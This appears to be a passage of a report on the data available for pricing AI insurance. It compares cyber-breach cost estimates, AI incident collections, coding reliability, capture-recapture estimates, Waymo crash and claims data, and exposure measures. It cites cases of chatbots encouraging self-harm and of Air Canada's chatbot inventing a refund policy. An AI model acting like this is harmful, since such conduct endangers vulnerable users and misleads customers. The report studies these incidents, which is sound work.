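Even a perfect forecast of stolen records would leave an insurer without a price, because it pays for lawyers, notification, lost business and settlements. Estimates of the cost per record vary enormously. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed a breach of 80 million records. Three ways of costing a breach that size, all of which Edwards and colleagues or Wheatley and colleagues describe, give very different answers:

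| Method | Implied cost of 80 million records |
|---|---|
| The Ponemon Institute's 2014 average of $201 per record | $16.1 billion |
| A curve by Jay Jacobs, in which cost rises with records to the power of 0.76 | $2.1 billion |
| Press reports on breaches above 50 million records, at $1 to $5 each | $80 million to $400 million |

The first method assumes that a breach's cost rises in proportion to its size. That is a poor assumption for large breaches, partly because a breach of a hundred times as many records doesn't require a hundred times as many lawyers. The choice of method also affects forecasts. Using the flat rate, Edwards and colleagues projected that US breaches would cost $8.9 billion to $179 billion over three years, but using Jacobs' curve, they projected only $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

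Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, some of which had cost figures. The typical incident cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. According to Wheatley and colleagues, Romanosky found that cost rose with the number of records to the power of 0.3, which means a breach ten times as large would cost about twice as much.

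This is good news for insurers, because it makes losses in money much less uneven than losses in records. Suppose that sizes follow Edwards and colleagues' log-normal curve for malicious breaches and that size alone determines cost. The number of claims needed for a fully credible pure premium would be:

- about 50 million if cost is proportional to records
- about 525,000 with Jacobs' curve
- about 2,850 with Romanosky's

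The real numbers would be higher, because breaches of the same size can differ in cost by a factor of five or more. The classical formula is also unreliable when tails are this heavy. Even so, the comparison suggests an insurer would learn more from a few thousand records of actual costs than from a much longer list of breach sizes.

The average loss can still be a misleading guide to the typical one. Wheatley and colleagues cite another commercial database with 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000, where the median loss was $1.5 million and the mean was $43 million. An insurer with a low policy limit would care mostly about the median, while one that covered losses in full would need the mean.

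### How insurers set prices anyway

US insurers generally have to file their rates with state regulators and explain them. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined these filings and found that few insurers were confident enough in their own claims experience to base prices on it. Others drew on industry reports, competitors' rates or experience with other kinds of insurance. Some charged a flat rate, while others adjusted the rate for revenue and industry. The more sophisticated insurers also used applicants' answers to security questions.

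This worked fairly well until ransomware spread. According to insurers' regulatory filings, claims on stand-alone US cyber policies rose from roughly 45% of premiums in 2019 to around 70% in 2020, and were still near 65% in 2021. Insurers responded by raising prices steeply, narrowing cover and demanding better security, such as a second login step for employees. Claims fell back below 50% of premiums in 2022.

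Breach notices gave insurers little help in tracking the growth of ransomware. An attacker who locks a company's files may not steal any personal data, in which case many state laws require no notice. Even when a company does send a notice, the number of records doesn't show how many days a factory stood idle. There were other warnings, such as an estimate, cited by Wheatley and colleagues, that global ransomware losses rose 15-fold between 2015 and 2017, to more than $5 billion. An insurer that tracked only the number of large breaches would have missed this increase, because that number was stable.

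AI insurers face a similar problem, since AI incident laws exclude many of the losses they would pay for. A second problem is ambiguous coverage. Trout and colleagues warn that AI could repeat the costly experience of cyber insurance, in which older policies covered a new risk that nobody had priced.

Cyber cover has since broadened again. The American Academy of Actuaries reports that insurers have dropped many of the lower limits they once put on particular kinds of loss, and have shortened the waiting periods before cover starts. It adds that these terms could tighten again after large losses. So the market recovered without solving its data problem, largely because insurers can change prices and terms every year.

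### Notices compared with claims and security scans

Breach notices have helped pricing modestly, most usefully by showing which companies are at greater risk. Wheatley and colleagues compared 735 breaches at 400 listed US companies with a list of 4,950 listed companies, most of which had no known breach. Breach frequency rose with a company's market value to the power of about 0.6, so a company ten times as large had about four times as many breaches. An insurer that charged in proportion to market value would therefore charge large companies too much for breach frequency. The comparison was possible because stock exchanges supply a complete list of companies, including those with no breaches to report.

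The result could be biased if large companies' breaches are more likely to become public. It also may not hold everywhere. Edwards and colleagues found no significant link between a university's enrollment and the size of its breaches.

Claims are better evidence of severity because they record what the insurer paid. But they leave out uninsured companies, losses too small to claim and costs above the policy limit. Old claims can also understate future costs. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that a past incident might have cost much more under today's privacy laws. Disputes over what a policy covers can put companies off buying insurance, which leaves insurers with fewer claims to learn from.

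Security scans have a different advantage because an insurer can get them before anything goes wrong. Some check a company's systems from the internet, and others use sensors inside its network. Because insurers can scan every applicant, the results include companies that have never had a breach. But the Academy finds that data on how well security weaknesses predict incidents is still limited. Fixing one weakness may not help much if an attacker can find another.

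The most useful data for pricing would combine all three. An insurer could scan its customers, record their claims and compare the scans with the claims. The Academy describes some practical obstacles. Insurers have no common way to classify cyber data, and many run old computer systems that lack fields for things like the method of attack. They also have to match their customer records to records from outside data suppliers. These problems seem easier to solve than estimating how many breaches go unreported, and insurers can work on them without a new law.

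Seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to pool data on cyber claims and threats. Trout and colleagues suggest it as a model for a shared AI incident database. Pooling addresses the shortage of claims data, but members still have to define incidents the same way and contribute data from bad years as well as good ones. Existing pools of other operational losses differ widely in what they capture. Wheatley and colleagues mention one with $4.2 billion of losses between 2012 and 2017, while another database holds nearly $70 billion from data breaches alone. The two cover different companies and periods, and neither is presented as complete. CyberAcuView mainly serves its members, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it has improved pricing.

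### Forensic reports and legal privilege

The report that investigators write after a breach is often the most useful account of it. It can show how the attacker got in, which defences failed and what would have stopped the attack. An insurer could use those details to decide which security measures deserve a discount, but customers or shareholders could also use the report to sue the company.

Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping that legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, will keep the findings out of court. That doesn't always work. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to give the forensic report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing it.

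Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often restrict who sees the findings of a breach investigation, tell investigators to leave out recommendations, and sometimes ask them not to write a report at all. Insurers may then pay for a breach without learning what caused it. The breached company's own security staff may not get the full findings either.

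Some of the data is missing because nobody wrote it down, so a law requiring companies to hand over existing reports wouldn't recover it. Insurers have some power to change this because they pay the claims. For AI incidents, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Policyholders would probably resist unless the law limited how opponents could use the report in court.

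## AI incident collections built from press reports

AI incident collections start mostly from press coverage, whereas breach datasets start from notices that the law requires companies to send. Companies disclose few AI incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Each collection's total therefore depends on the methods used to find, select and count incidents.

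### How each collection works

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). People send it news articles, and sometimes court filings or social media posts, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. The AIID includes alleged harms and near misses.

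The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and stories to discard.

The AIAAIC repository covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication. Its definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. On 5 May 2024, the repository held 905 entries and the AIID held 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

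The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label them. Adding the two counts together therefore counts every incident twice.

The latest figures come from the AI Incident Database's home page, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026):

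| Collection | Who selects events | What it admits | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Contributors and human editors | Harms and near harms | Entry number 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| AIM | Software, from news articles | Incidents and hazards | About 19,660 on 5 December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Contributors and human reviewers | Incidents and controversies | More than 2,200 |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AIID | Same as the AIID | 1,366 in March 2026 |

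### Different totals for the same period

Between spring and mid-November 2026, AIM gained roughly 4,400 entries, by the OECD's running count, while the AIID gained about 360. Many of AIM's entries record no harm. In spring, 37% of them were hazards. The newest ones in early December include a speech by the head of MI6 about AI risks and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to prepare for AI attacks on encryption.

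Other entries are duplicates. AIM processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the event may become a separate entry. It can also list the same event twice in one day, as it did on 4 December with a fall in the price of Bitcoin.

*A pragmatic classification framework* compares the two collections on US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Its researchers searched both collections for such cases, then looked through the results for those involving identifiable individuals.

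| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIM, all matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as the AIID for 2025 but covered half as many individual cases. AIM's matching entries rose almost tenfold in a year, while the number of individual cases behind them rose from one to three. Most of the difference came from repeated coverage of the same deaths and lawsuits, and from general articles about chatbots and mental health.

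*Whose Risks Count?* cleaned the data on a larger scale. It discarded AIM entries that involved no actual harm and merged records of the same event across the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. That is fewer than the 9,218 incidents that AIM alone had listed in spring. But 6,129 of the 9,001 came only from AIM, so AIM's wider search seems to find many events that human editors miss.

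### What the press covers

An incident has to get through six stages to enter one of these collections. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the collection has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the collection's definition. Losses compound across the stages, so if 70% of the incidents reaching each stage got through it, only about 12% of all incidents would enter the collection.

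Some kinds of AI incident are far more likely to reach the press than others. A shocking answer that a US chatbot gives a consumer can go viral within hours. *A pragmatic classification framework* contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim has the money to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

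Errors inside firms are even less likely to reach the press. If a company's AI purchasing agent pays some invoices twice, staff may recover the money without telling anyone outside the company. An insurer that covers such errors would find few of them in a press collection, even if they are common.

The press can miss nearly all cases of a harm even when it covers the subject heavily. The same researchers estimate that a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. That is a rough extrapolation from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, but even if it is a hundred times too high, there were still 40,000 such conversations, compared with the AIID's 12 entries.

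The count also depends on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, added about five years after it happened.

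The AIID has been growing faster overall. It added 36 entries a month from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton, and about 60 a month from August to mid-November. More incidents may have occurred, or the editors and contributors may have searched harder. An analyst would need a record of how much they searched to separate the two effects.

Press attention can also fade. Suppose journalists cover one in 50 cases of a new kind of failure at first, but only one in 500 once readers are used to it. If the number of failures grew fivefold over the same period, the number of reports would halve.

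Reliance on press reports makes trends in the mix of incidents hard to interpret. According to MIT, the share of AI Incident Database (AIID) entries that involve a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. AI systems may have become more reliable, scams may have grown faster than malfunctions, or the press may have stopped covering ordinary malfunctions.

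### Classifying causes and harms

Some taxonomies describe why an incident happened and others describe the harm it did. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and MIT's causal taxonomy deal with causes. MIT's domain taxonomy and the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, deal with harms. An analyst might code the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented like this:

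| Scheme | What it records | Air Canada's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure, each marked as known or potential | Answering customers' questions (known); language model (potential); fabricated answer (potential) |
| MIT causal | Whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it came before or after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
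| CSET | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has happened yet, and its type | Tangible, has happened, financial loss |
| MIT domain | One of 24 kinds of risk, in seven domains | False or misleading information |

An underwriter would want incidents labeled by both cause and harm. The cause suggests which safeguards to ask a customer about, and the harm shows whether a policy would cover the loss.

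A small change in the facts can move an incident to another category. *Whose Risks Count?* classifies wrong information that misleads someone as misinformation, and a wrong action by a system as lack of capability or robustness. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a refund, which is misinformation under these rules. If it had paid the refund by mistake instead, the incident would fall under lack of capability or robustness, although the airline might have lost the same amount.

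Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories fixes this but breaks comparisons with earlier years. The AIID hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, it has not applied any of them to its whole collection. MIT's tracker does label every entry, using a language model.

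### How often coders agree

Kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, is 1 if two coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently coded ten AIID incidents. Their kappa was 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act, but only 0.31 for severity of harm. The 0.31 looks worse given that this version of kappa gives partial credit for close ratings.

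The experts then discussed their disagreements and settled on joint labels, and MIT compared eight language models' labels with these. On severity, several models agreed with the joint labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement had been low. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level. However, MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the gain may not carry over to other incidents.

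*Whose Risks Count?* reports much better agreement. Its main coder, Claude Opus 5.5, had a kappa of 0.92 with a human coder across all labels on 100 incidents. A smaller Claude model recoded a tenth of the data, and kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. Both models come from the same company, so they may share some mistakes.

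The two results differ partly because the tasks differed. *Whose Risks Count?* gave its coders detailed rules for close calls and didn't ask them to rate severity. Coders seem to agree least on severity and deployer, the labels insurers need most, since severity drives the price and the deployer is often the policyholder.

Even accurate coding can distort the count of a rare category. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents involve fraud, and a coder mislabels 5% of the fraud cases and 5% of the others. The coder finds 95 real fraud cases but adds 45 false ones, so the total is 140, which is 40% too high.

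One way to deal with this is to show which labels are in doubt. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models classify 6,639 incidents independently, then separated the cases on which the models agreed from those on which they didn't. An analyst could then recalculate any result without the disputed cases. The paper treats its counts for harms such as discrimination as less reliable than those for security flaws, partly because the harm counts rest on 342 AIAAIC entries that read like news stories.

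### One incident or a thousand

Suppose one faulty model gives bad advice to 1,000 customers and costs each of them $500. An analyst could record one incident with a loss of $500,000, or 1,000 incidents with losses of $500 each. The total is the same, so the pure premium is too, as long as frequency and severity use the same definition of an incident.

Counting 1,000 losses from one fault as 1,000 claims or as a single claim still matters for credibility. The classical formula gives 1,000 claims a weight of 0.96 and a single claim a weight of 0.03. The lower weight is more accurate, because the losses all came from one fault, and next year might bring no such faults or several.

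How losses are grouped into incidents can also affect what the insurer pays. Suppose losses total $500,000 and the customer bears the first $10,000 of each incident. The insurer owes $490,000 if the losses count as one large incident and nothing if they count as 1,000 small ones. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider stating in their policies when several losses count as one event.

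The AIID's entries vary widely in scale. One covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Another covers a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). But when delivery robots from two companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, each crash got its own entry, so a simple count gives the crashes twice the weight of the scam.

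A language model estimated that the 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries about general patterns, so the total depends almost entirely on whether the analyst includes those two.

If AIID editors file repeat failures as "variants" of earlier incidents, the number of incidents can stay flat while the same failure keeps happening. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines a variant as an event that resembles an earlier incident in its causes, harms and system. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeats as an open question. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in these records, including about the extent of harm, is unavoidable.

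### Estimating what every list missed

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists count animals in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is already tagged.

Suppose that list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of list B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should contain about 40% of those too, so:

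total = 200 / 0.4 = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Between them the lists have 290 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed 210.

The method assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Press-based lists break this assumption because famous incidents tend to appear on all of them. The same invented lists could come from a much larger total:

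| | All incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Obscure | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

There are 1,000 incidents here, but the formula gives 500. Famous incidents are a tenth of the total but four fifths of the overlap between the lists, so both lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right total, since 80 × 60 / 48 is 100 famous incidents and 120 × 90 / 12 is 900 obscure ones. In practice, fame is a matter of degree, which makes the groups hard to separate, and the estimate for obscure incidents would depend heavily on just 12 shared ones.

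Other mistakes, such as missed matches, make the estimate too high. If the analyst recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the lists describe them differently, the estimate would rise to 667. *Whose Risks Count?* told its language model to keep records separate when the match was uncertain. That rule avoids losing real incidents, but it would inflate this kind of estimate.

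The lists also have to be independent. MIT's tracker and the AIID overlap completely, so the formula would return the AIID's total and imply that it had missed nothing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, dropped a plan to use two global accident lists to estimate how many events were missing, because it already included both lists.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, but figures in *Whose Risks Count?* allow a rough one. It found 2,872 different incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC combined. At the time, the AIID had about 1,650 entries, judging by its numbering, and AIAAIC had about 2,200. The two therefore shared about 980 incidents, and an overlap of that size implies a total of about 3,700. That total must be too low, because the same study identified 9,001 incidents.

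Famous incidents could explain the shortfall, but the calculation is also sensitive to missing entries. The study left out events before 2016 and may have merged some entries within each list. The estimate would be about 5,000 if this removed 10% of each list and about 11,000 if it removed 20%. The study's data are public, so someone could probably count the overlap directly instead of inferring it.

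An insurer would also want to know how large the missing incidents were. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of deadly incidents that no reporting system recorded and the number of people who died in them. The same approach could estimate missing AI losses, but only if the lists recorded losses.

Comparing press-based lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of press coverage. For example, if a company quietly recovers its duplicate payments, the incident will be missing from all of the lists. To estimate how many such incidents there are, an analyst needs at least one list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or companies' own logs.

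## Incident reports matched to a measure of use

Automated vehicles are the main AI application for which analysts have incident reports, insurance claims and a good measure of exposure. Companies that operate them in the US must report crashes to a federal regulator, and one, Waymo, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.

The crash reports can also be used to check press-based collections such as the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the database's vehicle incidents by the autonomous miles that companies drove in California and got 1.67 per million miles, which implies about 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles in four years. For a slightly shorter period, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 736 crashes in the federal reports. The database therefore had roughly one crash in 19,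 or at best one in four of the 159 that seemed serious enough to report to the police. The figure of 1.67 isn't a true crash rate, because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.

### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021, mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. At first, almost any physical contact with a self-driving car qualified. One report describes a car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot.

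An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 added minimum levels of property damage for reporting a crash, similar to those for police reports, typically $1,000. The law firm Sidley says in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eases some reporting duties. Reports per mile could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 even if the cars crashed just as often.

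Mondaq reported in 2025 that the order would expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned a permanent rule. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the reports for three years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyses public data that run to August 2026, so companies seem to have kept filing.

The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but the lack of mileage data from other companies makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

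### From crash reports to a crash rate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, paid for Teoh and colleagues' study. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, filed its own report on each Cruise crash. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, and two more with too little information.

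For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the written account whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was therefore about 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

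The result depends heavily on that judgement. Teoh and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation with other thresholds:

| Which driverless Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that met the study's basic criteria | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

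The top row isn't a fair comparison, because the human figure leaves out minor bumps that drivers never reported. But someone who divided the number of federal reports by Waymo's miles without reading the reports could easily conclude that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

The federal data offer some evidence that the judgements were sensible, since they mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. But written accounts can leave out important facts. When Jang had a language model classify a larger set of crashes, the model labelled 47% of those with a named police agency as not reportable, nearly always because the operator's account didn't mention the police.

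Other fields in the federal data can mislead too. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded its cars as having a remote one. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, a search for crashes with no operator finds 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is light. In 791 of the 2,450 incidents in the full dataset, only the automated car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

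### Choosing the human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every crash. Waymo's safety data page cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Teoh and colleagues accounted for this by removing minor Waymo crashes. Waymo instead divides the reported human injury rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that are reported.

Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below a human benchmark of 3.91 that is corrected for under-reporting. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.66 and the reduction 73%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities.

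Waymo also adjusts for place. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters little in some cities and a great deal in San Francisco:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | The same, divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.35 |
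| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 7.25 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still almost four times as high, probably mainly because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. The periods also differ. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.70 is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 63% below the 1.87 in the table. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer for judging its current service, but the lower one would be more suitable for an insurer covering a fleet in the suburbs.

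Empty cars also affect the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Insurers do pay for fewer injuries as a result, but this saving would shrink if Waymo's cars carried passengers more often.

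### Results, criticism and replies

The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that, regardless of fault, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company's newer figures, in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), cover 271 million miles to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes. An independent study by Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction of 81%.

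Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues also note. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. For an insurer, the human average is a reasonable starting point, because car insurance prices already cover careless drivers.

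Quartz (2026) reports two other criticisms, that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The second is particularly important for pricing. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. So the absence of fatal crashes over that distance is weak evidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

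### What insurance claims add

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with those for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, and its claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively. Against newer cars with driver assistance, a tougher comparison, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

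Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. If claims follow a Poisson process and the human rates are treated as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions are about 77% to 95% for property damage and 71% to 99% for injury. Eleven claims are therefore enough to show that Waymo's claim rate is much lower than the human rate.

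Eleven claims are far too few to set a price. The classical formula gives them a weight of about 0.10, and at Waymo's claim rate it would take nearly 2.5 billion miles to reach the 1,082 claims needed for full weight. An insurer that used the injury interval alone might expect anything from less than one injury claim to about seven over the distance that produced the 11 claims. The claim counts also don't show how much each claim cost. In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the insurers' association NAMIC argues that insurers still need credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they can rate automated miles differently.

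An insurer that treated each crash report as a claim would overestimate claim frequency more than tenfold. The crash reports in Jang's pricing study come to about 5.4 per million miles, while Swiss Re and Waymo found 0.43 liability claims per million miles. Many crashes lead to no liability claim because they are minor or somebody else's fault.

The pricing study also tests whether crash data from one city can help set a price in another. It uses 648 Waymo crashes and about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. A credibility method that compares variation within and between cities gives each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. For Boston, which had no record, the model predicts between 0.14 and 8.3 crashes per million miles, with a median of 1.2.

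Even that wide range is probably too low. The lowest rate among the four cities with a record was 2.9, yet the medians for all three new cities are below 1.2. The formula for new cities omits the effect of software version, and in the model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes raises the rate roughly sixfold. The omission shows how hard it is to apply one setting's rate to another, even with better exposure data than most AI insurers have.

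### Cruise and incomplete reports

In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. An incomplete report, like a death filed as a malfunction in MAUDE, can hide how severe an event was without changing the number of events, and mileage data wouldn't correct the error.

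Cruise's crash rate is also unknown. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police. That would be 8.2 crashes per million miles, twice the human average in the study, if Cruise had driven 5 million miles, but only half the average if it had driven 20 million.

Jang's first study compares the mix of crashes, so it doesn't need data on miles driven. In serious rear-end crashes, for example, automated cars were much less likely than human-driven ones to be the car that hit the other. Like disproportionality analysis of medical devices, this method doesn't give a crash rate.

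### What to count for general-purpose AI

General-purpose models have no agreed equivalent of miles. A good measure of exposure should rise roughly in step with expected losses, and the obvious candidates can grow at very different speeds. Suppose that incidents at a company double in a year, while its use of AI grows as follows:

| Measure | Growth | Apparent change in incident rate | How it can mislead |
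|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 times | None | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who runs agents all day |
| Messages | 4 times | 50% lower | One message can ask for a fact or start a day's work |
| Tokens | 40 times | 95% lower | A model that reasons at length uses far more for the same job |
| Spending | 2.5 times | 20% lower | Prices change, and in-house models may not appear |
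| Agent hours | 5 times | 60% lower | A faster agent can do more damage in an hour |
| Tasks | 8 times | 75% lower | Someone has to decide what counts as one task |

These figures are invented, but they show how one company's record could support claims ranging from no improvement to a 95% fall. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are an especially unreliable measure of use. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains, and that Google's totals include AI built into every search. Greater efficiency lowers token counts, and providers count tokens differently.

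Spending has a similar problem. If the price of a given amount of work halves, a company can do twice as much for the same money, and its incidents per dollar may double even though its systems are no less reliable.

Tasks are probably the best of these measures for agents, if insurers group them by what the agent can do. Sending 1,000 payments and summarising 1,000 documents create very different risks. Miles have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. Unlike with tasks, analysts can adjust for this using decades of data on human crashes by place.

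### The incident-to-usage index

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance services and employs Trout, has made the most ambitious attempt to calculate an incident rate for general-purpose AI. It wanted a figure like deaths per vehicle mile but decided that the available data could not support an absolute rate, so it compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use from 2023 to 2025.

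The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's figures on notices it received under an EU law on online content, its own moderation actions, and child safety reports
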